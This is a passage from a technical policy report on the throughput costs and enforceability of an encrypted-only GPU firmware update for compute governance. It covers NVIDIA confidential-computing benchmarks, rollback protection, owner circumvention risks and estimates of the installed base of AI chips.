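| Model and GPUs | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | 21.0% lost | 29.7% lost |
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | 18.0% lost | 32.3% lost |

LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs nearly as many commands and exchanges, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step. Software probably matters too, since Asad and Grunseid used Megatron, NVIDIA's library for large-scale training, while Verma and Drean used a simpler fine-tuning tool.

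The studies disagree about the cause. The H200s, whose NVLink traffic was unencrypted, lost about as much as the B300s, so fixed overhead per command and per exchange must account for most of the H200 loss. It quite possibly accounts for much of the B200 loss as well. Asad and Grunseid instead attribute the whole loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs, which cannot be right for the H200s. The models and software differ too much to say firmly how much of the loss each cause explains. If fixed overhead does dominate, better firmware and software could reduce it, whereas a limit in the encryption circuits would be permanent.

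### Functions that CC mode removes

Some operations stop working altogether with encrypted links. One of the most useful for AI is arithmetic inside the NVSwitch. Normally, eight GPUs can each send their results to the switch once, and the switch adds them up and sends the total to every GPU, a form of multicast. Without this feature, the GPUs have to exchange partial sums and add them themselves, which takes more bandwidth and some of their computing power.

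Blackwell loses this function because its switches handle only encrypted numbers. Verma and Drean write that Hopper keeps it because Protected PCIe mode trusts the switch. However, NVIDIA's release notes list the multicast commands as unsupported in that mode too. NVIDIA has not explained whether its communication library has another way to use the switch on Hopper.

CC mode also makes it harder to find out why a program is slow. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU disables performance counters, which record what it is doing, because an attacker could use them to infer a tenant's activity. The usual timer for GPU work is also unreliable and sometimes gives negative durations. Some AI software times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, so a bad timer can lead it to keep a slower version and leave the program permanently slower.

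NVIDIA's operations guide lists further calls that fail. Programs cannot register existing CPU memory for fast GPU access, share GPU memory with graphics software, or make certain copies involving arrays. Ordinary AI frameworks mostly avoid these calls or have alternatives, but a company with its own code might have to rewrite parts of it.

An encrypted-only mode might be able to keep some of these functions, because it would not have to hide a tenant's data from the owner.

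| Function | In CC mode | In an encrypted-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up results in the switch | Unavailable on Blackwell, unclear on Hopper | Lost unless the switch also gets keys |
| Direct network access to GPU memory | Unavailable | Possible if the GPU and network card can share keys |
| Performance counters | Disabled | No need to disable them |
| Accurate GPU timers | Unreliable | No need to restrict them |
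| Registering existing CPU memory | Unavailable | Lost if it lets the GPU read unencrypted data |

### Direct network access and large training runs

The most serious loss for training across many servers is direct network access to GPU memory (GPUDirect RDMA). Without it, data sent between servers must pass through the CPU at each end. Asad and Grunseid point out that this puts the traffic on the same slow encrypted path as other transfers between the CPU and GPU. None of the three papers (Asad and Grunseid, Verma and Drean, Yin and Wang) measured the effect, and all the training figures come from single servers.

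For a rough estimate, suppose many eight-GPU servers train a 70-billion-parameter model together and combine their results after each step. At two bytes per parameter, the results take up 140 gigabytes, or 17.5 gigabytes for each GPU in a server. The usual method has each GPU send about twice its share, or 35 gigabytes. That would take 0.7 seconds at a network card's full 50 gigabytes a second, but 3.5 seconds at the 10 gigabytes a second that one program typically gets in CC mode.

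If the exchange can run alongside the arithmetic, training might lose almost no speed. If the GPUs have to wait for it, a 10-second step takes 13.5 seconds and throughput falls by 26%. CC mode makes waiting more likely because copies that normally run in the background block the CPU thread that started them. Using several secure channels at once would help, but nobody has published a test with all eight GPUs in a server doing this.

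NVIDIA had not restored direct network access by mid-2026. Its August 2025 release notes list some missing functions that "might be enabled in a future release", but direct access is not among them. The 2026 release notes for its confidential-containers software announce multi-GPU support for the B200 and B300 but do not mention direct access. Asad and Grunseid found it still blocked on a B200 server running a 2026 driver. They expect inline PCIe encryption to make it possible eventually.

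### What would carry over to an encrypted-only mode

The NVLink bandwidth loss on Blackwell would probably carry over to encrypted-only firmware, because the same circuits would encrypt the same bytes whoever supplied the keys. The switch would probably also still lose its ability to do arithmetic. The extra delay of about 10 µs per exchange is harder to predict. It appears on Hopper without NVLink encryption, so it comes from another part of CC mode, which NVIDIA might be able to leave out.

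The CPU link could be faster or slower than in CC mode. A guarantee processor in a network card would encrypt in hardware and avoid the limits of CPU software. The GPU's copy engines would still have to decrypt the data, but Yin and Wang's best result shows they can handle at least 34 gigabytes a second, about half of what PCIe can carry in each direction.

However, commands would have to pass through the guarantee processor to reach the GPU. If this added 5 µs to each command, the 181-launch step would take 0.9 milliseconds longer with separate launches, but only 5 µs longer as a CUDA graph. The processor would also have to handle traffic from the CPU and from other servers at the same time.

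Each study tested the GPU's protection and the confidential virtual machine together, so the results do not show how much of the loss comes from the CPU encrypting its own memory, which an encrypted-only mode might not need. But Asad and Grunseid, like NVIDIA, used ordinary virtual machines as their baseline. A company that now trains directly on the host and had to move to virtual machines could lose additional performance that these tests did not measure.

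The benchmarks don't include the time to check attestation reports and distribute keys after a restart, but this should be minor. If it added a minute to each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's 54-day training run, the total would be less than eight hours, or 0.6% of the run.

### The loss for a 10,000-GPU cluster

The table applies the single-server results to a cluster of 10,000 GPUs on a training run that would take 90 days without encryption. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, each extra day costs $720,000. "Equivalent GPUs lost" is the number of GPUs whose normal output the cluster would lose.

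| Measurement | Throughput lost | Equivalent GPUs lost | Length of run | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, mixture of experts | 10.0% | 1,000 | 100 days | $7.2 million |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, 16-bit | 11.7% | 1,170 | 102 days | $8.6 million |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, 8-bit | 19.4% | 1,940 | 112 days | $15.6 million |
| Verma and Drean, H200, full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 1,800 | 110 days | $14.2 million |
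| Verma and Drean, B300, full fine-tuning | 21.0% | 2,100 | 114 days | $17.2 million |
| Verma and Drean, B300, LoRA | 29.7% | 2,970 | 128 days | $27.4 million |
| Verma and Drean, H200, LoRA | 32.3% | 3,230 | 133 days | $30.9 million |

The LoRA rows matter least here, because companies build clusters of this size mainly to train whole models. The remaining rows show a loss of 10–21%, equivalent to 1,000 to 2,100 of the 10,000 GPUs. Electricity costs would rise less than running time, since Asad and Grunseid found that GPUs draw less power while they wait. The Hopper rows assume that NVLink stays unencrypted. If Hopper GPUs had to encrypt it and training took 3.03 times as long, as in Lee and colleagues' tuned result, 10,000 of them would do the work of about 3,300.

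Traffic between servers could add more delay than all the overheads inside them. Based on Asad and Grunseid's 16-bit result, the 10-second step would take 11.3 seconds, or 14.8 if the GPUs also had to wait 3.5 seconds for the network. The cluster would then lose about a third of its throughput, equivalent to 3,300 GPUs, and the 90-day run would take 133 days. An update that let network cards exchange encrypted data directly with the GPU could avoid most of the 3.5-second wait.

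## Security analysis: whether owners could switch the mode off again

Once installed, an encrypted-only update could probably stop most owners from switching a GPU back to readable links. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already reject firmware without NVIDIA's signature, and NVIDIA already blocks some downgrades. However, owners would have to install the update themselves, so those who wanted to keep readable links could decline it. A skilled owner with physical possession of the chips might also defeat the update on some of them, and NVIDIA never designed CC mode to withstand such attacks.

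### The owner as the adversary

A threat model lists the attacks a design must withstand and those it may ignore. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that CC mode must withstand software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, replayed data, software rollback and basic physical attacks such as a probe on the PCIe wires. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who may control the host's operating system and management controller, install a different VBIOS, and unplug a GPU or move it between virtual machines.

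CC mode is already designed to guard against a hostile operator, but only one who threatens the tenant's data and code. In an encrypted-only scheme, the owner may simply want to turn the mode off.

| Action by the operator or owner | Effect in CC mode | Effect in an encrypted-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| Turns encryption off | The tenant can notice and withhold data | The owner escapes the rules |
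| Reinstalls older firmware | The tenant's check can reveal it | The chip must refuse, or an outside checker must find out |
| Cuts the power | The tenant loses work | The GPU stops computing, which breaks no rule |
| Breaks into the confidential virtual machine | The attacker can read the tenant's data | Little changes if a guarantee processor holds the keys |
| Attacks the chip with specialist equipment | NVIDIA excludes this threat | The owner has years in which to try |

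In CC mode, the operator might deny service to a tenant, whereas in an encrypted-only mode, NVIDIA or whoever controls the keys might deny service to the owner.

Physical attacks are also a greater concern. A technician attacking a customer's GPU in a cloud data centre has limited time and could get caught, while an owner can work in private and risk ruining a few chips. Gu and colleagues think that opening a modern GPU's package to probe its internal connections would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip, but researchers have published physical attacks on comparable protections.

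An attack is less of a threat to a rule about large training runs if the attacker has to repeat the work on every chip. If a specialist needed two days per GPU, switching the mode off across a 10,000-GPU cluster would take 20,000 working days, or about a year for 80 people. A flaw that software could exploit on every chip would be far more serious because it wouldn't require this labor.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert owners, who want to avoid being caught, and overt owners, who no longer care. Seals and cameras may deter covert owners. Stopping an overt owner would require hardware that permanently disables the accelerator when someone tampers with it, and a firmware update cannot add such hardware.

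They think software checks based on confidential computing are probably insecure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access, but may be enough for domestic regulation, where a major effort to defeat them would be hard to hide. An encrypted-only update would depend on much of the same hardware security, so it would probably be more useful within one country than between rival governments.

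### What would make the change last

Suppose the owner of a B200 has installed firmware version 20, which allows only encrypted links, and now wants readable links back. If NVIDIA had removed the readable mode from that version, neither the control bit nor the "devtools" setting could restore it. Secure boot would reject homemade firmware, but rollback protection would be needed to stop the owner from reinstalling version 19.

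Owners might also be able to switch the mode off by installing an older driver, because the GPU firmware bundled with it still has a valid signature. Blocking only old VBIOS versions would not prevent this. The start-up code would need to check the version of everything the driver sends, or at least ensure that none of it could reopen a link.

An encrypted-only update would also have to keep the JTAG debugging port, which CC mode disables, closed at all times. Engineers might need the port to diagnose a faulty chip, so NVIDIA could sign a permit that opens it on one named GPU and prevents that GPU from joining a cluster until it has restarted normally.

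Some boards have a second security chip, outside the GPU, that helps check firmware. Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA engineer's description of a start-up sequence that begins with this chip when it is present. The chip and unchangeable code inside the GPU both check the first piece of GPU firmware. The chip could also enforce a minimum firmware version, but NVIDIA would have to confirm that it can store the version number securely.

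Attestation would show which GPUs had taken the update, but each report describes a GPU at one moment. If the owner could reinstall version 19, a GPU might pass a check on Monday and run with unencrypted links on Tuesday, so the checker would have to keep requesting new reports. With rollback protection, a GPU could prove that its stored minimum version was 20 and could never fall, and one report would then be good evidence about its future as well.

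A report might be able to include that proof. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a respondent said that the signed measurements cover the VBIOS, the firmware loaded by the driver, and fuses. Fuses are one-time switches in the silicon, and some chips use them to store a minimum firmware version. NVIDIA has not published which of Hopper's fuses the measurements include.

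### The rollback block in Hopper firmware 1.8.0

The closest thing to a permanent update on Hopper is a rollback restriction in NVIDIA's compatibility matrix. For owners who use "Secure AI" (NVIDIA's name for CC mode and Protected PCIe mode) with firmware package 1.8.0 or later, NVIDIA says that rolling back to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". It does not explain how the rollback is blocked, whether the block uses fuses, or whether it also applies to owners who have never turned on either mode.

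NVIDIA's Jetson computers show how fuses can block a firmware rollback. According to NVIDIA's guide *Rollback Protection*, the hardware stores the version number used for the rollback check, typically in fuses. Software can change a fuse from 0 to 1 but not back, so later software cannot lower the stored number.

On NVIDIA's car computers, burning the fuses is a separate step from installing the firmware. NVIDIA says the start-up software checks that the customer has opted in and that voltage and temperature are suitable before burning them. If the conditions are wrong, the computer starts without burning the fuses and tries again at the next boot.

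NVIDIA's tools can also physically change a Hopper chip after sale by burning fuses in it. An NVIDIA advisory describes a repair for certain Hopper GPUs with faulty memory. Before a GPU would be returned for replacement, diagnostics burn fuses to permanently disable the bad memory channel. The advisory does not show that Hopper has spare fuses for recording firmware versions or that 1.8.0 uses any.

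The notice could also have a less drastic explanation, because "not supported" sometimes means only that the manufacturer has not tested something and will not help if it goes wrong. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* use the same words about downgrading a network card below one 2025 release, also without describing a mechanism. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a chapter called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade", so downgrades are ordinarily possible on at least some parts of these servers.

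Incompatible data formats could also prevent a downgrade, even without a security check. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* warns that some direct updates between Blackwell VBIOS versions might fail and suggests that the firmware's data structures are the cause. A similar change in Hopper's 1.8.0 package could block a return to earlier firmware.

A laboratory could narrow this down with an H100 it was willing to lose. It would record an attestation report under 1.7.1, install 1.8.0, record another, and try to return to 1.7.1 with CC mode on and then off. If the card rejected the older firmware, that would show that the block is technical. A change in the fuse measurements would suggest that fuses were involved, although NVIDIA would have to confirm what each fuse does.

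Even a permanent block on downgrading below 1.8.0 would not keep CC mode on. Hailu describes a server running firmware 1.8.1 and still includes the command for turning the mode off. The notice also does not rule out downgrades between later versions, such as from 1.9.0 to 1.8.0.

The release is a more useful precedent for getting owners to update. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes listed 1.8.0 as the minimum package for both secure modes on the H100 and H200. Owners who wanted those modes with NVIDIA's current software therefore had to install firmware that restricted downgrades. The minimum VBIOS versions for the H20 and H800 export models were lower, so their owners did not face the same pressure to update.

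### Owners who never install the update

An encrypted-only mode would enforce its rule on updated GPUs, because the chips themselves would block unencrypted links. On GPUs without the update, firmware and attestation can at most allow detection, meaning that someone else can find out what the chip did or could do.

For example, an authority might ask a company for attestation reports from 10,000 registered H100s. Suppose 9,500 prove that they run version 20 and cannot return to an earlier version, 200 report version 19, and 300 send nothing. The authority knows that 200 chips lack the update, but those chips still work normally. The 300 that sent nothing might be broken, in storage, sold or training a model on a network with no outside connection, and attestation cannot show which.

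The update would take too little time to give most owners a good reason to refuse it. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists about 11 minutes per server for the GPU portion of its July 2026 release. But owners have to download the package from NVIDIA's support portal and install it, so they will need a reason to do so, such as a legal or contractual obligation.

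NVIDIA could design future drivers not to run on GPUs with old firmware, and owners would eventually need those drivers for new AI software. The pressure to update would build slowly, because an old driver would still run the programs it already supports. A company that wrote its own training software could put off updating for longer than a small firm that relied on ready-made tools.

NVIDIA could also limit technical support and replacement parts to updated machines, and install the new firmware on GPUs that came back for repair. This would matter in a large cluster, where hardware fails often. A determined owner could still keep spare GPUs or take parts from broken servers.

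Customers and partners could refuse to work with GPUs that fail attestation. NVIDIA can already revoke its approval of firmware after release. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a revoked driver or VBIOS is "no longer usable", and the user must switch to another version. Revocation affects only the attestation check, so a GPU running a revoked version would still compute.

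NVIDIA could also put the old firmware on hold for a few months before revoking it fully. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a warning that appears in the attestation result when a certificate is on hold. The delay would give cloud companies time to update and customers time to find another supplier.

Owners would face much stronger pressure to pass the check if they needed a secret that was released only to servers that passed. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes a key-release service whose policy covers both the CPU and the GPU. Suppose an AI company encrypts a model's weights and rents them to a hospital. The service would give the hospital's server the decryption key only after the server passed the check. An old GPU would still work, but it could not run that model.

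A frontier AI developer may not need any such key. It can train its own models on its own GPUs with its own software, with no customer checking the hardware during training. Partners may therefore have the least leverage over the companies most relevant to a limit on large training runs.

Inspection does not depend on what the owner needs from others. Inspectors could choose GPUs at random from a declared cluster and ask each for a new report while watching the machine. If 5% of the GPUs had not updated, a sample of 60 would very probably include at least one of them:

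1 − 0.95^60 = 0.954, or about 95%

If only 1% had not updated, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same confidence. Inspectors can therefore detect widespread refusal without checking every chip. Sampling cannot find GPUs in a building the owner never declared, and inspectors would still need a way to confirm that each report came from the GPU in front of them.

Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing a chip's licence only if auditors have received evidence of compliance. The licensing authority could then use renewal as leverage over later updates, but an owner would first have to install the licensing firmware.

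### Faulty updates and stolen keys

If owners could not return to the previous firmware version, a faulty release could leave a whole fleet idle. Even a minor mismatch could do this, as NVIDIA's memory repair shows. The repair shut off a faulty memory channel, which changed the GPU's attestation measurements. NVIDIA's advisory lists five driver versions that might treat this legitimate change as a failure, and it recommends version 550.127.05 or later. Today, the owner of a repaired GPU can explain the false alarm to a security team. If a guarantee processor needed a valid attestation report before releasing keys, the GPU would be unusable until someone corrected the check.

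Expiring certificates could cause problems even if the firmware itself worked. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 notes say that the certificate servers use to approve the card's start-up software is changing because a Microsoft certificate from 2011 is nearing expiry. Servers must recognise the new certificate to keep using secure boot with the updated cards. A guarantee processor in a network card might depend on this type of certificate as well as on the one that proves its identity to the GPU.

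Owners may need to update firmware quickly to fix security flaws. *CVE-2024-0141 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in the VBIOS of eight-GPU Hopper systems that might have let a tenant with access to a GPU put it in a bad state and deny service to others. After an update, rollback protection can keep an attacker from reinstalling the flawed version.

NVIDIA could reduce the risk of a faulty release by installing the new firmware first and permanently blocking older versions later, as its car computers do. It might install version 20 on 100 GPUs in a 10,000-GPU cluster, run them for a month, then update the rest. Each GPU would raise its minimum firmware version only after a further trial period. Until then, an owner could return to version 19, but attestation would show that the change was not yet permanent. This would make the release much safer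 but delay full enforcement by weeks or months.

A trial period would not help if someone stole NVIDIA's signing key or forced the company to misuse it. Secure boot cannot distinguish a thief's signature from NVIDIA's if both use the same key. An attacker could sign firmware that reopened the links, which would defeat the rule, or firmware that stopped the GPUs from working. Rollback protection could make recovery harder if the malicious firmware raised the stored minimum version above NVIDIA's latest genuine release.

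Guarantee processors could introduce a similar weakness. Petrie and Aarne propose fitting several from different manufacturers and comparing their decisions, but warn that a single compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the accelerator. With three processors, two could outvote the third. Fitting three would be practical in a new design, but adding them to every existing server would remove much of the appeal of a firmware update.

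Letting owners approve updates would protect them from a stolen key or a government order. A standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops open hardware designs, allows a device to check firmware against a key that the owner installs. It also provides a separate key that locks or unlocks this arrangement. But an owner who could reject a malicious update could also reject an encrypted-only one. If an outside authority held the locking key instead, the owner would have to trust that authority. The standard would help only on chips that support it.

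Outsiders would also struggle to confirm what the update did, because NVIDIA keeps the firmware closed. An independent laboratory could test in thousands of situations whether an updated GPU accepted unencrypted data, but it could not rule out a hidden command that reopened a link or shut the chip down.

Attestation does not solve this, because the reference values come from NVIDIA. A matching report shows that a GPU is running the firmware NVIDIA approved, not that the firmware is safe. Intel notes that even its local GPU check relies on NVIDIA's service for reference values and certificate status. NVIDIA could let reviewers from several countries read the source code and confirm that it produces the firmware on the chips. Without a check like this, a foreign government would have to trust an American company that the update contained no hidden off switch.

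## Chip counts: how much of the installed base could take the update

In autumn 2025, eight-GPU Blackwell servers accounted for about 3% of the AI chips sold since 2022 and about 7% of their computing power. They are the only systems in wide use for which NVIDIA has documented and released encryption on both PCIe and NVLink. The share of computing power rises to 37% if NVIDIA can also update its Grace–Blackwell racks, and to 64% if Hopper chips are also counted, although their NVLink traffic would stay unencrypted. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed most of the rest, and NVIDIA's firmware does not run on their chips.

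### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so the research group Epoch AI estimates them from financial reports, prices and analysts' figures. For NVIDIA, it starts with the company's reported revenue from data-centre computing, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. It splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using what NVIDIA's executives told investors, then divides each model's share by an average price.

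The estimated number of chips depends on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts revenue from the H100 and H200 at about $126 billion, which implies 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or about 5 million at $25,000.

Shipment totals from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, can be used to check these figures. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China, but he counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the Blackwell total is 3 million packages. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell. The Hopper figures agree fairly well, but NVIDIA's Blackwell total is slightly above 2.97 million, the sum of the upper ends of Epoch's quarterly ranges.

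Estimates for other makers are weaker. Epoch first estimated that Amazon had sold 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, then cut the figure to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its own count in February 2026. Epoch infers the number of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) from the revenue of Broadcom, which produces them for Google.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also counts them in H100-equivalents. Each chip's count is its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5 and an H20 as 0.15. The measure ignores memory and links, which also affect real performance.

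Sales figures overstate the number of chips in use, because Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips and new ones take time to install. By the end of 2025, makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch estimates that only 16 million were running, assuming chips take one quarter to install.

### The shares by class

The table adds up Epoch's January 2026 estimates for each model, except for Amazon, where it uses the later, lower figure. The counts stop around the end of October 2025 for NVIDIA and Google, in September for AMD and in December for the others. These cutoff dates explain most of the difference between the table's total and 20 million.

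Epoch does not split Blackwell sales by server type, but it calls the 72-GPU rack overwhelmingly popular. The table assumes that 80% of Blackwell GPUs went into Grace-based systems, with a range of 70–90%.

| Class | Chips (millions) | Share of chips | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell in eight-GPU servers | 0.5 | 3% (1–5%) | 1.3 | 7% (3–12%) |
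| Grace–Blackwell systems | 2.0 | 11% (8–14%) | 5.1 | 30% (23–37%) |
| Hopper | 5.9 | 31% (27–35%) | 4.6 | 27% (24–30%) |
| Ampere | 1.0 | 5% (4–7%) | 0.3 | 2% (1–2%) |
| Google TPUs | 5.7 | 29% (22–36%) | 3.1 | 18% (13–23%) |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2.0 | 10% (8–13%) | 1.1 | 6% (5–7%) |
| AMD | 0.8 | 4% (3–6%) | 1.0 | 6% (4–8%) |
| Huawei and Cambricon | 1.4 | 7% (6–9%) | 0.7 | 4% (4–5%) |
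| Total | 19.3 | 100% | 17.3 | 100% |

For the first row, the arithmetic is:

2.54 million Blackwells × 20% = 0.51 million; 0.51 ÷ 19.3 = 2.6% of chips

6.41 million H100-equivalents × 20% = 1.28 million; 1.28 ÷ 17.3 = 7.4% of computing power

Each range comes from moving one class to the low or high end of its estimate while keeping the others at their middle values. Blackwell's high end uses NVIDIA's figure of 3 million. In the first two rows, the assumed split between server types affects the result more than the number of chips does. NVIDIA could settle that split by publishing one figure.

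The table omits some chips and puts others in the wrong row. Epoch's NVIDIA data start in 2022, so they leave out Ampere GPUs sold in 2020 and 2021. Epoch counts the Grace-based GH200 together with other Hoppers. It excludes smaller AI chip families, such as Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, which it thinks hold less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Including these families would slightly lower every share in the table.

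How much of the base could take the update depends on what NVIDIA and the rule's authors would accept:

| Chips covered | Share of chips | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU Blackwell servers only | 3% | 7% |
| Adding Grace–Blackwell systems | 13% | 37% |
| Adding Hopper, with NVLink exempt | 44% | 64% |

The Grace racks make the largest difference. They probably have the necessary circuits, but NVIDIA has not documented a release that uses them. One engineering decision at NVIDIA could therefore change the share of the installed base that could take the update by 30 percentage points.

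The Hopper figure is an upper bound because it includes about 1.6 million H20s and H800s, the export models. Their owners may be the least willing to install an American update, and NVIDIA lists both models only for its single-GPU mode. The two models make up 27% of Hopper chips but only 7% of Hopper's computing power.

### Chips from other makers

Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon account for about half of the chips and a third of the computing power. Each company would have to write and sign its own update. Each would also have to check its hardware documents to confirm whether its chips can encrypt their links at full speed, because sales figures do not show this. The updatable shares above include none of these chips, so they would rise if any turned out to have suitable circuits.

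An update could be easier for Google to deliver than for NVIDIA. Google designs its TPUs and, until 2026, was their only direct buyer. It would not have to coordinate with dozens of server makers or persuade thousands of owners. Amazon is in a similar position. Epoch estimates that about a million Trainium2 chips were running at two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, by the end of 2025.

But the same concentration weakens the update as a restraint. If Google controls the signing key for its own chips, it can write firmware that reopens the links at any time, which most owners of NVIDIA chips cannot do because they lack NVIDIA's key. For TPUs, the rule would need a guarantee that does not rely on Google, such as a second signature from an outside body.

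Google's share matters more each year. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That is nearly two-thirds of the computing power of all the TPUs in the table.

### How the shares changed in 2026

The autumn 2025 shares are out of date. Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that world AI computing capacity had grown to 2.6 times its earlier level in a year. If that rate held throughout 2026, cumulative sales would have risen from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 52 million a year later, an increase of 32 million.

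Blackwell probably accounted for much of the increase. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) forecast in April that Blackwell would make up 71% of the high-end GPUs NVIDIA shipped that year. Rubin was late, and Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

For a rough estimate, suppose NVIDIA supplied 60% of the new computing power and Blackwell made up 60–90% of that. The range is wide because large late shipments of the faster Rubin chips would reduce Blackwell's share. Blackwell would have started the year at about 8.4 million H100-equivalents, allowing for sales in the last weeks of 2025.

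32 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 8.4 = 19.9 million, or 38% of 52 million

32 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 8.4 = 25.7 million, or 49%

So Blackwell would hold 38–49% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026, and Hopper about 9%. If a fifth of Blackwell GPUs were still in eight-GPU servers, those servers would hold 8–10% of the world total. The share that NVIDIA might be able to update, counting Hopper, would fall from 64% to 47–58%, but Blackwell would make up more than four-fifths of it, up from a little over half.

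Chip totals in the press can be misleading. Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* quotes a July 2026 *New York Times* article that credits Epoch with a figure of 20 million AI chips in data centres. That is probably the end-of-2025 figure for H100-equivalents, which measures computing power rather than the number of chips and was well out of date by July.

### How long old chips remain useful

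Petrie and Aarne count their 2.7–3.9 years from the launch of the next generation. An old chip rarely stops working in that time. It becomes less important because its owners' rivals have bought so much newer computing power. If the total grows by a factor g each year, the chips that exist today hold this share after t years:

share = 1 ÷ g^t

If total computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, today's chips would make up 8% of it after 2.7 years and 2% after 3.9 years, even if nobody retired any. If it grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, they would still make up 33% and 21% after the same periods. Petrie and Aarne's estimate therefore depends on rapid growth continuing, as they point out.

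Growth has slowed. Epoch earlier estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts the rate since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. The estimate still roughly holds at that rate, but another slowdown would make it less accurate.

Hopper first shipped in late 2022, so its predecessor, the Ampere A100, should have dropped out of frontier development between mid-2025 and late 2026. By autumn 2025, the Ampere GPUs sold since 2022 made up under 2% of computing power, which is consistent with that timing. Blackwell first shipped in late 2024, so Hopper should drop out between mid-2027 and late 2028.

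In December 2025, IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters, including the top seven, still mainly used Hopper. The list probably lags behind actual deployments, since companies do not announce every new cluster. IFP also wrote that earlier generations were used for frontier training for roughly four years. If that period starts at a chip's release, Hopper would be leaving frontier training around the end of 2026, earlier than Petrie and Aarne's range implies.

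Older chips stay in use for years by moving to other tasks. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip probably lasts three to six years, so the 62% of H100s and H200s that were sold or installed in 2024 would go out of service between 2027 and 2030. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* adds that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, which keeps older chips in its fleet for several years.

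Older chips also remain common in research papers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 15,327 papers citing the A100, about the same as a year earlier, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200 and 902 for Blackwell. This is weak evidence about industry, because papers appear long after the experiments and academics buy few new chips, but it shows that a six-year-old design can still have many users.

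Their share of inference is falling quickly, though. Li found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, because new chips improved in memory and links as well as arithmetic. At that rate, the chips that make up all of today's capacity would make up only 22% of it a year from now, compared with 38% if capacity is measured by arithmetic alone.

Whether this dilution solves the problem depends on what the rule is meant to do. If a government wants to monitor the most advanced models, which need more computing power each year, old chips will soon matter little. If it wants to stop anyone from exceeding a fixed amount of computation, old chips remain a concern until they break. Hopper's 4.6 million H100-equivalents could fill 460 clusters of 10,000 GPUs, no matter how small their share of the world total becomes.

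Timing also affects how much computing power an update would cover. CC mode on the H100 took about 16 months from first sales to general release. If NVIDIA started on an encrypted-only update in January 2027 and took as long, the chips that existed at the start would provide about 28% of computing power by May 2028, and Hopper only 2–3%. An update for Blackwell and Rubin would cover more, because customers would still be buying those chips while NVIDIA wrote it.

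Waiting for new hardware would take longer. Petrie and Aarne's 3.7–7.9 years, counted from January 2027, would end between late 2030 and late 2034.

### Options for chips that cannot take the update

A replacement network card could encrypt traffic between servers regardless of which chip they use. Petrie and Aarne think retrofits may be especially useful for countries that cannot buy NVIDIA's newest chips. They suggest that in a Grace–Blackwell rack, a guarantee processor could go into one of the eight drive slots in each tray, since owners may not be using all eight. However, a skilled owner might feed the processor false readings, because data from the GPU passes through other components before reaching it.

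Cost limits this option. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI companies would ordinarily tolerate extra costs of 1–2%, rising to 5% to comply with regulations and 20% with strong political backing. For a $25,000 H100, 5% is $1,250, which would have to cover the card, its installation and any enclosure. The budget would be larger if the percentage were applied to the cost of the whole data centre.

The card also leaves the GPU's other links readable, so an owner could add an ordinary card beside it. A sealed enclosure would make this harder, but someone has to fit and check the seals. If all 5.9 million Hoppers were in eight-GPU servers, there would be about 740,000 servers to seal. If each team sealed ten a day, about 300 teams could finish in a working year, which is feasible for a large programme. Repairs would be harder, since big clusters have several hardware faults a day and each one might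 mean breaking a seal.

Inspection is easier than the number of chips suggests, because a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors could visit their largest sites, compare the cables and network cards with a declared plan, and return without notice. They would see how the chips were connected that day, but the owner could change the wiring afterward.

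A limit on cluster size would let old chips keep working on smaller jobs. Regulators might allow up to 1,000 of them in one building, with no fast connection to chips elsewhere. Companies that use each server separately for inference would lose little. Enforcing the limit would still require inspection. An owner with many small clusters could also train across them over ordinary internet connections, though more slowly and with smaller models.

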